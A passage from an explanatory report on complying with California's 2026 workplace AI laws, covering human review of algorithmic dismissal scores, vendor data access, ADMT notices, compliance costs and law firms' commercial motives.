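CDF Labor Law recommends a "trained human decision-maker", but training is of little use if the person lacks the authority to decide. Suppose the retailer has a human resources assistant review dismissals, but only a regional director can stop one. The assistant comments that a score is misleading, the director never reads the comment, and the retailer dismisses the worker. The retailer has broken SB 947, which prohibits relying on a score that the reviewer has found misleading, and the assistant's comment is written proof of the violation.

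The retailer should give reviewers the power to stop a dismissal and should count how often they use it. If reviewers approve 300 flags in a row, a senior manager should recheck some of the files.

#### A contract silent on data access

In August 2027, a worker dismissed by a retailer asks for a description of the data behind a score. The vendor replies that its contract covers only the scores and that the rest is a trade secret. SB 947 places the duty to provide the description on the employer, so the vendor's refusal doesn't excuse the retailer.

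The retailer may be able to supply part of the answer from its own scanning records, but it can't describe data it has never seen. It should therefore test access in June, and not use any score for discipline if it can't get the data behind it.

#### Notices written too early

CDF Labor Law advised employers to draft notices in September. Drafting a template does no harm, but a company has to understand its software before it can fill in the details. For example, the retailer might write an ADMT notice saying that its hiring tool considers work history and test answers. If the vendor later discloses that the tool also uses applicants' home addresses, the notice is wrong, and the retailer has discovered a possible source of discrimination.

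The person who runs the tool should check each notice against the vendor's written answers. A software update that adds new data should trigger another check.

### What the work costs and who sells it

There appears to be no independent estimate of what the 2026 laws will cost companies. The California Chamber of Commerce cited compliance costs when it opposed SB 947 and SB 951, but Xinhua reported no figure. The legislature's fiscal analyses mainly estimate costs to the state, such as the cost of running the AI auditor program.

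In 2024, CalPrivacy estimated that its draft rules would directly cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It cut that estimate by more than half after narrowing the rules in 2025. The estimate includes cybersecurity audits and covers thousands of businesses, so it is little help in planning one company's budget.

A company can make a better estimate from its own numbers. If the retailer's software flags 200 workers a year and a careful review takes three hours, the reviews would take 600 hours a year, or roughly a third of one full-time job. At $60 an hour in pay and benefits, they would cost $36,000 a year, not counting legal fees or software changes.

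Law firms sell help with this work, and their alerts are partly advertising. Wiley Rein's alert ends by inviting readers to contact the authors, the last step CDF Labor Law recommends is to consult a lawyer, and Faegre Drinker labels its website as attorney advertising. Employment Practices Solutions sells training and consulting. Selling these services gives the firms a reason to publish before a bill is final and to make the work sound urgent, though it doesn't make their advice wrong.

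The retailer's own staff can handle the inventory, the vendor letters and the June trial. A lawyer is more useful for questions the laws leave open, such as whether a manager relied "primarily" on a score.
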